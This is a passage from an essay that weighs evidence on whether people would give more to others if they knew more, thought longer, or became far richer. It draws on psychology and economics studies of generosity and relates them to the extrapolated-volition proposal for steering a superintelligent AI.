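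Estlund's counterexample is Bill, who dumps his rubbish by the roadside because he is too selfish to dispose of it properly. Bill wishes he had more willpower, but he can't bring himself to do better. It would be silly to conclude that he therefore has no duty to stop. On Estlund's account, a person can do something if she would tend to succeed by trying and not giving up, so Bill can take his rubbish to the dump.

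Estlund then imagines a line of people behind Bill, each with the same excuse. If the excuse doesn't work for Bill, it doesn't work for the next person, or even for the whole human race. Otherwise, if people turned out to be cruel by nature, they would have no duty to be less cruel. Estlund accepts for the sake of argument that some duties would be unreasonably demanding. A parent may well be entitled to read to her children when she could be doing something more useful. But the justification has to be that this is a reasonable thing to care about, not that parents are certain to do it anyway. His argument therefore undermines Kagan's second suggestion but leaves the first open.

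Estlund (2015), in *Reply to Wiens*, defends the claim that people who can't will something may still be able to do it, which the political theorist David Wiens has challenged. The argument is convincing about rubbish but less so about the largest sacrifices. Estlund allows that phobias, addictions and compulsions may excuse people, and he sets those cases aside. Someone who can't make herself accept terrible pain for a stranger may be closer to a person with a phobia than to Bill. But most of the giving in this debate isn't like that, since almost anyone who buys a new car could have sent the money to a charity instead.

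Evidence about selfishness matters to anyone designing institutions. Estlund discusses a scheme in which everyone must earn as much as possible before tax but has the same income after it. Introducing the scheme would be a disaster if people would stop working hard, and he agrees that a proposal that ignores how people will behave is worthless. But it could still be true that people ought to introduce the scheme and work hard under it. He compares this to a professor who owes a journal a book review but always puts things off. Perhaps the professor should turn the review down, since he will never write it, but he really ought to accept it and write it.

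## Would people be more altruistic if they knew more and thought longer?

In Estlund's example, Bill wishes he had the willpower to stop dumping his rubbish by the roadside. Wishes like this count under CEV, as does what people would want if they knew more and "thought faster", which for Yudkowsky includes thinking longer and better. Knowing more and thinking longer might make people kinder, but more thought could also help them find reasons to keep their money. Researchers have tested small versions of these conditions.

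### A few more seconds

Ten studies reported in *Spontaneous giving and calculated greed* (Rand, Greene and Nowak, 2012) seemed to show that people are generous on impulse and become less so when they think longer. In one experiment, each of four anonymous players could contribute money to a common project. Players who had to decide quickly contributed more than those who had to wait. Rand and his colleagues suggested that people get into the habit of cooperating because it usually benefits them in daily life, and realise only on reflection that it doesn't benefit them in the game.

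The *Registered Replication Report* (2017) combined 21 attempts to repeat one of these experiments. In the original data, people under time pressure had contributed 8.6 percentage points more than those who had to wait. In the replications they contributed 0.37 points less, practically no difference. But 66% of the people under time pressure took too long to answer. When the replicators left out everyone who had broken the time limits, as the original analysis had, people under time pressure contributed about 10 points more.

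Excluding people who miss the time limit can create a difference between groups even if time pressure has no effect. Suppose a third of people naturally decide quickly and contribute 60% of their money, while the rest decide slowly and contribute 45%. Nearly everyone can wait when told to, so the average in the waiting group is 50%. Under time pressure, only the quick people answer soon enough to count, and their average is 60%. The groups differ by 10 points, although the time limit hasn't changed anyone's decision.

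Across about 80 experiments on cooperation, encouraging people to rely on intuition raised contributions by about 2 percentage points. Much of this increase came from six experiments that told participants to follow emotion rather than reason, an instruction that may have hinted at what the experimenters hoped to see. Without those six, the increase was about 1 point and could easily have been due to chance.

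In *Altruism, fast and slow?*, Fromell, Nosenzo and Owens (2020) pooled 60 experiments in which 12,574 people divided money with a passive recipient or donated to charity. To limit how much people could think, researchers had hurried them, tired them, or made them remember a long number while they decided. On average, people gave 0.015 standard deviations less under these conditions, though the true effect is probably between a fall of 0.07 and a rise of 0.04. Fromell and colleagues found little evidence that this small average hid opposite effects, with some people becoming more generous and others less. In particular, they found little evidence of a difference between men and women that earlier work had reported.

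Individual studies disagree. In *Contextualised strong reciprocity explains selfless cooperation despite selfish intuitions*, people who had to wait contributed slightly more on average (6.50 versus 6.20). *The Games We Play* found that time pressure made givers in the dictator game less generous, while *Age-dependent changes in intuitive and deliberative cooperation* found that it made most age groups more generous but had no effect on adults of working age. Capraro (2023), in *The Dual-Process Approach to Human Sociality*, concludes from a broader meta-analysis that intuition mostly favours self-preservation. On this account, people instinctively avoid getting hurt, hurting others or ending up with less than someone else, so their intuitions are not simply generous or greedy.

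None of these experiments involves much reflection. Capraro (2019) notes in an earlier version of his review that the time limits are usually five to ten seconds, and that participants can think for as long as they like while reading the instructions. In the study where waiting slightly raised contributions, people under time pressure took about 5 seconds on average and those who had to wait took 28. The evidence suggests that people aren't selfish just because they are in a hurry, but we can learn almost nothing from it about what a year of thought would do.

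### What donors don't know

Donors are badly informed about what their money achieves. Caviola, Schubert and colleagues, in *Donors vastly underestimate differences in charities’ effectiveness*, found that ordinary people thought the best charities for the global poor were about 1.5 times as effective as the average one, while experts estimated about 100 times. When participants learned how large the difference was, they gave more to the most effective charity and less to an average one. The Happier Lives Institute (2025), which recommends charities, cites this finding as a reason to tell donors how much charities differ.

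If the experts are right, a donor who moves $100 from an average charity to one of the best does a hundred times as much good at no extra cost. Better information could therefore make people's altruism far more useful without changing how much they are willing to give up. Some donors wouldn't move their money, though. Caviola (2021) reports that people choosing between causes tend to pick the one with the most personal appeal, even when they know that another charity would do more good.

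Dean Karlan and Daniel Wood tested whether people give more when they learn that a charity works. According to J-PAL's *Donor Response to Aid Effectiveness in a Direct Mail Fundraising Experiment*, they worked with Freedom from Hunger, an American charity that offers small loans and business training to poor women. Some previous donors received a letter with a story about a woman the charity had helped. Others received a version whose last paragraph instead described scientific evidence that the programme worked. Overall, the evidence made no difference to whether people gave in the next five months or how much.

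Donors who had previously given $100 or more gave 14% more on average than the comparison group, an increase of $12.98 from $92.17. Smaller donors were 1.4 percentage points less likely to give, down from 27.5%. Karlan and Wood suggest that large donors care more about results, and that the dry paragraph spoiled an emotional appeal for the others. Their explanation is plausible, but a difference like this can also appear by chance when researchers split a sample, so it would be good to see the result repeated.

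People may also underestimate how rich they are by world standards. Dietmar Fehr, Johanna Mollerstrom and Ricardo Perez-Truglia found that Germans tended to place themselves too low in the global income distribution, but correcting them didn't increase their support for policies to reduce global inequality. Facts seem to matter more when people wrongly think they are already doing a lot. Americans tend to guess that foreign aid makes up a large part of the federal budget. In polls by KFF, a health policy organisation, the share who thought the country spent too much on aid roughly halved when interviewers told them that aid was about 1% of the budget.

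More knowledge could make some people give less. A woman who thinks $50 will save a child's life might learn that it actually costs $5,000. If she is a linear giver, she may then stop giving altogether, even though she is as altruistic as before.

Perhaps knowing more should include knowing what hunger is like, not just how many people are hungry. Batson's experiments showed that vivid knowledge of one person's situation can increase helping, but it can also make people less fair. In a 1995 study, he and his colleagues told participants about Sheri, a seriously ill child on a waiting list for treatment. Of those asked to imagine how Sheri felt, 73% chose to move her ahead of children who were in greater need or had waited longer, compared with 33% of those who had tried to stay objective. CEV would have to give people vivid knowledge of everyone affected, including the other children on the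 list. Nobody knows how that would change people's concern for others, but it would at least supply facts they prefer to avoid, such as those the dictators could have uncovered with a free click.

### What moral arguments do

People can't learn how much they ought to give from facts about charities alone, so some researchers have tested whether philosophical arguments increase giving. Eric Schwitzgebel, Christopher McVey and Joshua May ran four experiments in which participants read an argument for giving, a story about a child helped by donations, both, or neither. Participants who had a chance of winning $10 could promise some of it to charity. The story raised donations by about a dollar, while the arguments had no detectable effect.

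Schwitzgebel and the psychologist Fiery Cushman then held a contest for an argument that would work better. Matthew Lindauer and Peter Singer won with one about trachoma, an infection that can blind children. Most parents would pay at least $25,000 to save their own child's sight, but $25 can save the sight of a child in a poor country. Any parent who thinks that child matters more than a thousandth as much as their own should therefore give the $25. People who read this argument pledged $3.98 of a possible $10 on average, compared with $2.58 in the control group.

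That is a rise of 54%, so arguments can increase giving. But the winning entry also includes a request to picture one's own child going blind, which may explain part of the increase. Readers still kept about $6 of a possible $10, even if all of them accepted the reasoning. The argument requires them to give the recipient a weight of only one-thousandth, far below the one-sixth that the typical participant in a social-discounting study might give to a near-stranger. People may have stopped at an amount that felt decent. They also decided within minutes of reading, so the experiment can't show whether the argument would have any effect a month later.

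Experiments on eating meat give a better idea of how long such effects last. In 2020, Schwitzgebel, Bradford Cokelet and Singer published a study of 1,143 students in large philosophy classes. Some students read an article against eating factory-farmed meat and discussed it for 50 minutes, while others did the same with an article on charitable giving. Afterwards, 43% of those who had discussed meat agreed that eating factory-farmed meat was unethical, compared with 29% of the others.

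The researchers also obtained 13,642 campus restaurant receipts from 495 of the students. Among larger purchases, the share that contained meat fell from 52% to 45% in the group that had studied the ethics of meat, and stayed at 52% in the other group. A second study by the same researchers found a drop from 30% to 23%, and again no change among students outside the class. Both studies tracked purchases only in the weeks around the lesson.

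Andrew Jalil and his colleagues found a similar effect that lasted much longer. Students at an American college who attended a talk about meat, health and climate change were 5.6 percentage points less likely to buy meat, and the effect showed no sign of reversing over three years. They also heard that eating less meat was good for them, which gave them a selfish reason to change. Many could probably switch to another dish on the same menu for about the same price, so these results don't show that a class could persuade people to give up a tenth of their income.

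### Do ethicists behave better?

Professional ethicists have spent far more time thinking about ethics than a student who discusses an article for 50 minutes. If moral reflection makes people more altruistic, ethicists should be unusually altruistic. Schwitzgebel and Joshua Rust tested this in 2014 by surveying 198 ethics professors, 208 other philosophers and 167 professors in other departments in the United States.

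Schwitzgebel and Rust found that 60% of ethicists thought it was morally bad to eat the meat of mammals regularly, compared with 45% of other philosophers and 19% of professors in other fields. But 37% of the ethicists said they had eaten such meat at their last evening meal, as did 33% of the other philosophers and 45% of the other professors. Ethicists also had stricter views about giving to charity, but their views were less closely related to how much they said they gave than those of the other two groups. The researchers could check directly whether professors answered emails that appeared to come from students, and ethicists did no better at this. Ethicists did not clearly behave better than both other groups in any of the eight areas the researchers studied.

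Philipp Schönegger and Johannes Wagner repeated the survey with 417 professors in German-speaking countries in 2019. They mostly found the same thing, except that the ethicists there disapproved more of eating meat and also ate less of it.

The surveys are weaker evidence than the experiments with students, because professors chose to study ethics rather than being randomly assigned to it. People who find it hard to be good might be especially drawn to ethics, in which case studying it may have improved them from a lower starting point. Many ethicists also work on questions that have little to do with how they live. Even so, if years of reflection on morality usually made people much more generous, some sign of it should have appeared in the surveys.

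Schwitzgebel's explanation is that most people aim to be about as good as their peers, not to meet an absolute standard. An ethicist who decides that eating meat is wrong, but sees that most of her colleagues eat it, can keep eating it and conclude that she is no worse than they are. If this is right, a person who reflects alone may change her opinions without changing her behaviour much, but she might change both if everybody around her reflected too.

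### Thinking together

Under Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), an AI would work out what people would want if they knew more and had "grown up farther together". By "together", he means that the AI should consider how people would influence each other as they developed, rather than what each would become in isolation. He hopes that this influence includes social forces that make people nicer.

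Experiments disagree on whether talking things over makes people more generous. When Timothy Cason and Vai-Lam Mui had teams play the dictator game in 1997, the teams were more generous than individuals. Wolfgang Luhan, Martin Kocher and Matthias Sutter found in 2009 that teams were less generous, and that the most selfish member had the strongest influence on the team's decision.

Longer discussions sometimes shift opinion further. In the late 1990s, Texas electricity companies brought random samples of customers together for a weekend to read balanced information, question experts and talk in small groups, a method developed by the political scientist James Fishkin. The share willing to pay more on their monthly bills for renewable energy rose from 52% to 84%. But they were only saying what they would pay, they would benefit from cleaner air themselves, and they could expect their neighbours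 to pay as well. The weekend may therefore have made them better informed or more confident in one another without making them more altruistic.

No experiment comes close to the reflection that CEV would involve, which might last far longer than a lifetime and include everyone. The experiments described here lasted between a few seconds and a weekend, and usually changed one thing at a time. They show that small amounts of information and argument can have modest effects, some of which last, but large amounts might have quite different effects.

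### Wanting to be kinder

People have wishes about their own wishes. In a 1971 paper, the philosopher Harry Frankfurt gave the example of an addict who craves a drug but wants not to crave it. Yudkowsky's example is Fred, who wants to kill Steve out of hatred but hopes to become someone who doesn't hate anybody. If the killing would horrify Fred once his hatred had faded, Yudkowsky wouldn't count killing Steve as part of Fred's volition. In the same way, selfishness might not count as part of people's volition, but only if they would be glad to be rid of it.

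Frankfurt also noticed that someone can want to have a desire without wanting to act on it. A doctor who treats addicts might want to know what it feels like to crave the drug without wanting the craving to make him take it. Similarly, a man might like to feel more compassion for refugees without wanting to give them half his salary. Asking people whether they want to be more compassionate doesn't show whether they want to act on that compassion or only to feel it.

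Most people want to change something about themselves, but becoming kinder usually isn't their main goal. Erika Baranski and her colleagues surveyed 13,278 students in more than 50 countries and found that about 60% were trying to change their personality. Of those who said what they were working on, about 14% wanted to be more agreeable, a trait that includes kindness and patience, while 30% wanted to be calmer or less anxious. This means roughly 8% of all the students were trying to become more agreeable, though others may have wanted to without trying.

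Jason Riis, Joseph Simmons and Geoffrey Goodwin asked young people in 2008 which traits they would improve with a safe pill. Only about one in ten would take one to become kinder or more empathetic, far fewer than would take one to improve their memory or concentration. They were least willing to change the traits they considered most fundamental to who they were. In 2020, Goodwin and Jessie Sun likewise found that people were less interested in improving moral traits such as honesty and compassion than in becoming less anxious or more sociable.

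Sun, Goodwin and their colleagues asked 1,818 people how they could become more moral, and the most common answer was compassion. The best predictor of how much people wanted to make the change was whether they thought it would improve their own lives. So people wish to be kinder, but the wish is fairly weak and partly selfish. These studies measure interest in changing, not how much more people wish they gave, so we can't use them to estimate how far the limit on giving would move if people knew more and thought longer.

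People may want so little moral improvement because they think they are already good. Most rate themselves as more moral than average, and Batson's participants who flipped a coin to assign tasks felt fair even though they kept the better one. If people knew themselves better, they might have a stronger wish to change. CEV's conditions could therefore reinforce each other, and experiments that change one condition at a time would not detect this effect.

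### Would the improved self be you?

Even if researchers could predict what people would want under ideal conditions, it isn't obvious why those wishes should count for more than the ones people have now. Peter Railton proposed in 1986 that what is good for someone is what he would want his actual self to want if he were fully informed and thinking clearly. His example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and longs for milk. He doesn't know that he is dehydrated and that milk would make him feel worse. A fully informed Lonnie would want his actual self to drink clear fluids instead.

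This explains why Lonnie should listen to his better-informed self, since both want him to feel better. But the theory is about what is good for Lonnie, and an informed egoist might still want nothing for anyone else. Railton didn't expect information alone to make Lonnie moral. He explained moral rightness separately, by asking what would be rational if everyone's interests counted equally.

In *The Moral Problem* (1994), Michael Smith argued that people have a reason to do whatever they would want themselves to do if they were fully rational, meaning that they had all the facts and had made their desires as coherent as possible. He thought that all fully rational people would want the same things, and that if they wouldn't, nobody would have reasons of this kind. If Smith is right, enough facts and thought would remove the difference between a selfish person and a generous one. But they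 might agree on something less than full impartiality, for example that everyone should put their own children first.

Smith also distinguishes an ideal self who gives advice from one who sets an example. A squash player who has just lost badly might be so angry that he would punch his opponent if he went over to shake hands. A calmer version of him would shake hands, but would advise the real player to leave the court. Similarly, a woman's ideal self might happily live on $3 a day but advise her to give away a tenth of her income, because she would come to resent giving more and then stop. People could therefore keep a limit even after extrapolation, because their ideal selves would take into account how they would react to giving more.

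Bernard Williams, who described George the chemist, thought that a person's reasons depend on the motives he already has. He allowed for correcting false beliefs, so a man who wants a gin and tonic and mistakes a bottle of petrol for gin has no reason to drink it. He also thought that people could discover new desires by deliberating and imagining. But if a man treats his wife cruelly, and no sound reasoning from anything he cares about would lead him to stop, Williams would call him cruel without claiming that he had a reason to be kinder.

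Most people aren't like this man. If Batson is right that they care about others at least a little, deliberation could build on that concern and might lead them to help distant people as they already help a friend. But on Williams's view, it wouldn't necessarily do so. A woman who counts a stranger's welfare at a sixth of her own could know every relevant fact, reason perfectly, and still give it that weight.

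A more basic worry is that becoming fully informed could change a person so much that her original self would have no reason to trust her new judgement. Connie Rosati argued this in 1995, on the grounds that a fully informed person would have to know what very different lives are like from the inside. The change could also be for the worse. Allan Gibbard suggested that an honest civil servant might start taking bribes if he realised vividly enough what the money could buy him.

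Yudkowsky uses "distance" to mean how hard it would be to explain a person's extrapolated wish to her present self. At a short distance she would readily agree, at a medium distance she would first need a long education, and at a long distance she would find the wish incomprehensible. The distance is short for a donor who would switch charities on learning that another was a hundred times as effective. It is probably at least medium for a mother who, after centuries of thought, would care no more for her own children than for anyone else's. Yudkowsky wanted the AI to be much more cautious about acting on distant wishes than about obeying distant warnings.

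### When people don't want advice

A superintelligent AI could also just explain to people what they would think after reflecting, and let them decide. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue in Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) that this might not change much. They accept that AI could let each person simulate millions of years of her own moral thinking, but she would still have to want to act on the results.

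People might not act on the conclusions they would reach after long reflection. For example, you might suspect that after countless years of reflection you could no longer justify treating your partner's interests as special, and would spend the money for their birthday present on something else. Most people would buy the present anyway. People might also limit the reflection in advance, much as politicians choose advisers who already share their outlook. And someone who only wants what is best for himself can ask an AI how to get it without asking what would be best for everyone.

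Hearing the arguments might not help. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare it to explaining the importance of online privacy to a Sumerian priest in 2500 BC. An argument that would persuade someone after a million years of thought may not persuade her in an afternoon, unless she already wants to defer to her idealised self. They suspect that most people today would dismiss the idea of deferring in this way, expect reflection to leave their views unchanged, or find their idealised selves alien. Some people may avoid acquiring moral beliefs that would motivate them to act, as people sometimes avoid lectures about giving to charity. If moral beliefs don't motivate people, they may accept the AI's arguments and carry on as before, roughly as American ethicists seem to do with arguments against eating meat.

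MacAskill and Moorhouse mainly ask whether nearly everyone would come to share the correct moral view and act on it. That is a very high standard, and people could fall far short of it and still become much more generous than they are now. The claim about how most people would react is also a guess, and people might get used to consulting wiser versions of themselves if the advice kept turning out well. But the general point is persuasive, because advice works best on people who already want it, and the evidence on wishes to be kinder suggests that most people want it only weakly.

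CEV may not avoid the problem, even though the AI would not have to persuade people before acting on their extrapolated wishes. Yudkowsky says that the AI should extrapolate people's wishes only in ways that they would want it to. Someone who finds her impartial self alien might not want the AI to act on that self's wishes, even if she would happily let it correct her mistakes about charities. The AI would then have to either respect her objection as it stands or ask whether she would still object after more reflection, and asking that already assumes that her more reflective self has the authority to decide.

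## Would people give a larger share if they were far richer?

Advice from a wiser self helps only people who want it, but greater wealth could lead people to give more without any persuasion. With the same preferences, the satiable giver described at the start gives nothing when he has 300 units and 99.96% when he has a million. If most people are like him, they would give away most of their wealth if they became very rich.

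MacAskill and Moorhouse discuss this argument from abundance in their Forethought essay. They expect advanced AI to make the people who decide how society uses its resources millions or billions of times richer than people are now. Most people want some things for themselves and some for others. A second house improves its owner's life less than the first did, and a tenth may not improve it at all. But to someone who wants to save children from malaria, the thousandth child may matter as much as the first. Once she is rich enough, she will get more of what she wants by spending her next dollar on saving children, even if she cares about them only a little.

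If the satiable giver cared less about others, he would only have to be richer before he gave away a large share. If he cared a tenth as much, he would keep the first 40,000 units instead of the first 400, but he would still give away 96% of a million.

### Which wants run out first

The argument depends on people's wants for themselves running out faster than their wants for others. Suppose Ana, Beth and Carol each have $51,000 a year and give away $1,000, or about 2%. When Ana doubles what she spends on herself, an extra dollar of that spending is worth a quarter as much to her as before. When she doubles what she gives, an extra dollar of giving is worth half as much. For Beth, both values halve. For Carol, the value of an extra dollar spent on herself halves, while the value of an extra dollar given falls to a quarter.

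If each woman keeps *x* thousand dollars and gives *y* thousand, Ana chooses *y* = 0.0004*x*², Beth chooses *y* = 0.02*x*, and Carol chooses *y*² = 0.02*x*.

| Income | Ana gives | Beth gives | Carol gives |
|---|---|---|---|
| $51,000 | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| $600,000 | 17% | 2% | 0.6% |
| $5 million | 50% | 2% | 0.2% |
| $1.05 billion | 95% | 2% | 0.01% |

At $51,000, we couldn't tell these three women apart by their donations. Someone like Carol may mainly want a new roof for the village church, or the feeling of having done her part, and neither takes much money. Kahneman and Knetsch's survey on famine relief suggests that some donors are like her.

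### What people give now

Americans as a whole look most like Beth. Uchida (2026), in *Key takeaways from Giving USA on 2025 philanthropy trends*, reports that individuals' donations fell to 1.7% of disposable income in 2023, the lowest share since 1995, and have changed little since. The share peaked at 2.4% in 2000 and again in 2005. Average incomes rose by more than half after inflation between 1995 and 2025, but people didn't give a larger share. Declining church membership may have hidden some increase in other giving. The figure also excludes bequests, which Giving USA puts at $62.19 billion in 2025, compared with $394.2 billion from living donors. Including them would bring the share to about 2%.

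Comparing richer and poorer households gives a similar result. *Generosity Across the Income and Wealth Distributions* (Meer and Priday, 2021) used a national survey that follows American families over time. Families with more money were more likely to give and gave larger amounts, but the average share of income they gave stayed between about 1.4% and 2%. Ana, by contrast, would give less than 1% of a $17,000 income and about 12% of a $400,000 income. However, according to The NonProfit Times' *Generosity Across Income And Wealth*, wealthier people in the same study did give a larger share of their income.

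Older studies often found that the poor gave a larger share of their income than the middle class. This is partly because many people with low incomes aren't poor. A retired woman with $2 million in savings and an income of $20,000 who gives $2,000 has given a tenth of her income but only a thousandth of her wealth. According to the Stanford Social Innovation Review, about 40% of low-income people who gave a tenth of their income were retirees with substantial assets.

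### A hundred euros for a millionaire

Paul Smeets, Rob Bauer and Uri Gneezy (2015) played the dictator game with Dutch people who had at least €1 million in the bank. When the recipient had a low income, these millionaires gave an average of about €71 out of €100, far more than the 28% people typically give in the game. They were less generous in a version where the recipient could reject the offer, so they don't seem to have given for strategic reasons.

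The result shows that rich people can be very generous with a small windfall, but €100 is at most a ten-thousandth of what these people had in the bank. If the recipient's poverty was a good reason to give up this €100, it was just as good a reason to keep sending money from their own accounts. The satiable giver would treat the windfall and their own money alike, but the millionaires apparently didn't, since they were still millionaires. We therefore can't infer from the 71% they gave what share of their wealth they would give.

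### Are the rich less generous?

In a 2015 analysis of large surveys from several countries, Martin Korndörfer, Boris Egloff and Stefan Schmukle mostly found that people of higher social class were more likely to donate and volunteer. Paul Piff and his colleagues had claimed in 2010 that people of higher class are less generous, which would weaken the abundance argument if wealth itself were the cause. In one of their studies, 115 people divided ten points with a stranger, and those who ranked themselves lower in society gave more. But Angelos Stamos and his colleagues found no such pattern in two preregistered replications published in 2020.

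Surveys can overstate how generous the rich are if rich people feel more pressure to seem generous, and experiments can overstate it because a few dollars mean less to them. Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Stoop (2021) avoided both problems in *Higher socioeconomic status does not predict decreased prosocial behavior*. They put 360 stamped envelopes into the wrong letterboxes in a Dutch city. Half went to households with an average wealth of about €2.5 million, and half to households with about €27,000. The envelopes were thin enough for people to see a postcard from a grandfather to his grandson Joost, together with either a banknote or a bank-transfer card that only Joost could use.

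| What the envelope contained | Rich households that returned it | Poor households that returned it |
|---|---|---|
| €5 or €20 in cash | 77% | 28% |
| A transfer card for €5 or €20 | 86% | 48% |

The transfer card is the better test of kindness because only Joost could gain from it. Financial pressure probably explains some of the difference between rich and poor households, since poor households returned fewer envelopes as more time passed after payday, while rich households showed no such trend. After Andreoni and his colleagues adjusted for this pressure and for the distance to a postbox, the rich were still about 31 percentage points more likely to return the card. They also cite two failed replications of work by Piff's group, but these concern a 2012 paper on unethical behaviour, not the 2010 claim about generosity.

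In a further test, households could earn €20 for themselves by posting an envelope. The poor posted 60% of these and the rich 69%. The rich therefore posted envelopes more often for Joost than for €20 of their own. This fits the abundance argument well, because another €20 hardly matters to them, while a small kindness to a boy and his grandfather still does. Perhaps some rich households also distrusted the offer.

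But returning a letter takes about three minutes, and richer people don't have more hours in the day. In an experiment that PsyPost describes, Andreas Tutić and his co-authors had people divide money in one game and time on a menial task in another. People of higher status gave more money but less time. Having more of something may therefore make people more generous only with that thing.

### What recipients of cash do

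People who become rich may differ from others in many ways, so it helps to study people chosen at random to receive money. OpenResearch, an American non-profit, gave 1,000 people on low incomes $1,000 a month for three years, and gave a comparison group $50 a month. The group receiving $1,000 increased their financial help to others by about $22 a month, or a little over 2% of the extra money. This is close to the share of income Americans give to charity, although much of the help presumably went to family and friends.

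In Mexico, Manuela Angelucci and Giacomo De Giorgi found that when poor families received government cash, their neighbours who didn't qualify also consumed more, partly because they received more gifts and loans. In Kenya, Dennis Egger and his colleagues studied one-off grants of about $1,000 to more than 10,000 households. Neighbours became better off there too, but mainly because recipients spent money at local businesses.

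People also do some of this sharing reluctantly. Pamela Jakiela and Owen Ozier found that Kenyan women would accept a lower return on an investment to hide their winnings from relatives. Like the Chicago households that ticked the "do not disturb" box, they preferred not to be asked.

People shared far more in the $10,000 experiment, but the total also included pleasures they shared with friends, so it is hard to say how much of the difference reflects generosity. In all these studies, people still had plenty of ordinary things to buy, and none of the studies came close to the level of wealth at which, according to the abundance argument, generosity would outweigh self-interest.

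### What billionaires do

MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that billionaires together give away about $50 billion a year. Billionaires own about $16 trillion, so if they earn an assumed 5% a year after inflation, their income is $800 billion and they give away about 6% of it. At that return, the average billionaire would have an income of more than $250 million, and Ana would give away about 90% of an income that size.

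The $50 billion figure comes from a calculation in the footnotes to the Forethought essay. People with more than $30 million gave an estimated $190 billion in 2022, and billionaires own about a quarter of this group's wealth. If billionaires give in proportion to their wealth, they gave about $48 billion. They may not give proportionally, but the figure is probably about the right size, because the fifty biggest American donors gave about $16 billion in 2024 and a third of all billionaires live in the United States.

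The 6% also depends on the assumed return. With a 3% return, the share given would be about 10%, and with an 8% return, about 4%. Dividing the gifts by wealth instead of income avoids this assumption and gives about 0.3% a year. An Econlib post gives 0.35% for sixteen of the richest Americans, after dropping the most and least generous from a slightly longer list.

A more serious problem is that billionaires spend only a small part of their income on anything. MacAskill and Moorhouse think donations may be 20% to 50% of their total spending. That would mean they spend $50 billion to $200 billion on themselves, or roughly $17 million to $67 million each. Much of the rest of their income stays invested. So the abundance argument seems right that spending on oneself levels off, but most billionaires don't give the remainder away. They may want to keep control of a company, leave a fortune to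 their children, or stay ahead of other billionaires.

Some of them may also be planning to give later. Warren Buffett gave away very little of his fortune until he was 75, and then began giving away most of it. Estimates based on a single year would make someone like him look selfish for most of his life. They also include gifts to donors' own foundations, which may not help anybody for years.

Billionaires also differ widely from the average in how much they give. In 2025, according to Uchida, MacKenzie Scott gave $6.65 billion, Michael Bloomberg $4.3 billion, Bill Gates $3.7 billion and Buffett $1.34 billion. Their total of about $16 billion is a third of what MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate all the world's billionaires give in a year. A few billionaires therefore behave somewhat like the satiable giver, while many others give hardly anything.

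### Wants that never run out

Future technology may also give very rich people more ways to spend money on themselves. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that someone could want 2,000 years of bliss twice as much as 1,000 years, or 2,000 blissful copies of himself twice as much as 1,000. In a summary of their essay, MacAskill imagines people collecting galaxies like stamps. Others might want a larger work of art than their rival's, in which case no fixed amount would be enough.

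A single want of this kind can make the abundance argument fail. Suppose the satiable giver also wants copies of himself, and each unit he spends on them adds 0.03 to his utility, however many he already has. Because a unit given to others still adds only 0.025, he gives nothing at any level of wealth, although he cares about other people as much as before. Abundance therefore leads someone with a weak concern for others to give only if all his stronger wants can be satisfied.

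It isn't clear how many people have such wants. In a 2013 Pew Research Center survey, 56% of Americans said they wouldn't want medical treatment that let them live to 120. But many of them probably imagined decades of frailty, and people who felt young at 119 might answer differently. If wealth could always buy more healthy years, every gift would shorten the giver's life, and few people today accept even a small risk of death for a stranger.

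Filling a galaxy with copies of oneself is a less convincing example of selfishness. A copy that has its own experiences is arguably another person, so someone who creates a galaxy of happy copies has benefited a great many people, though he chose them out of vanity. Most people would probably prefer the company of others to copies of themselves anyway.

Competition for rank may be the most realistic threat to generosity among the very rich, since people already spend heavily on it. Two rivals who each want the larger monument could spend everything they own and still rank the same as if both had built small ones. They would do better to agree on a limit, if each could check that the other kept to it. People can also compete by giving, as donors do when they pay for a hospital wing with their name on it, but then they may care more about the size of the wing than about the patients.

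Some wants without a natural limit are neither selfish nor altruistic. A ruler might want as many temples to his god as possible, whether or not anyone benefits. MacAskill and Moorhouse conclude that most of a vast fortune will go to whichever wants diminish most slowly, and that these may not be altruistic. They expect people to give a larger share than now, but they don't think the argument shows that people would give most of what they have, which seems about right.

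### From billions to galaxies

The evidence from today's rich fits this conclusion but can't establish it. Suppose nobody wants to spend more than $100 million a year on themselves. Few people today would reach that limit, and most billionaires could stay below it without giving anything away. But someone with a million times the income of a person earning $50,000 a year would receive $50 billion a year, and would have 99.8% of it left after spending $100 million. Nobody has observed what people do with that much money year after year when they have no company to control and no need to save.

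Billionaires are also an unusual group, because someone who gave away most of her money at thirty is unlikely to have become one. Ordinary people might be more generous than billionaires if they suddenly had as much. But they might also find fewer causes to give to, since much of today's giving responds to hunger and disease, and a society that rich could end both. People would then have to care about something less familiar, such as creating additional happy lives, to keep giving on a large scale.

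The history of whole countries is a little more encouraging. The economic historian Peter Lindert found that around 1900, governments in today's rich countries typically spent less than 1% of national income on pensions, welfare and health. They now spend about a fifth. Much of this money goes back to taxpayers when they are old or ill, so it is partly insurance, but some of it helps strangers in ways that poorer generations didn't.

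Even if people gave the same share of their wealth, they would give more as they grew richer. The blogger Scott Alexander jokes in *You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership* (2026) that, because the AI executive Dario Amodei has pledged to give away 10% of his wealth, the worst that can happen to anyone else is to own a moon in one of his galaxies. In *Open Thread 415*, Alexander adds that people without investments could stay as well off as they are now if the rich and the government passed on 1% of their wealth after a hundredfold increase, or 0.0001% after a millionfold increase.

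This is a good reply to the fear that everyone else would starve, as long as the rich give to the people who need it. Americans now give only about a thousandth of national income to international affairs, and people with that much power over others might come to enjoy it. The reply doesn't help with goals that can always use more resources. If future people could turn any amount of wealth into more good lives, a society that gave away 2% would create far fewer such lives than one that gave away 90%.

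## What would an AI do if it followed the extrapolated wishes of partly selfish people?

Rich people today decide for themselves how much to give away. Under coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), a single AI would act for everyone, guided by the extrapolated wishes of billions of people who mostly put themselves first. The outcome would depend on how selfish those wishes were and how the AI combined them.

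### Whose wishes, and what counts as agreement

Yudkowsky wanted the AI to model the mind of every living person, extrapolate each one's wishes, and act where those wishes agree. It wouldn't extrapolate the wishes of animals, the dead or people who don't exist yet, so they would count only as far as living people turned out to care about them.

Agreement grows with the number of people who share a wish and with how strongly they hold it, and it shrinks when others object, so a confused preference held by 60% of people might lose to a strong, clear preference held by 10%. Yudkowsky also wanted the AI to need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. Where wishes conflict, or where the AI can't predict them, it should leave the matter open for people to decide. If it found no agreement on anything, it should shut down safely.

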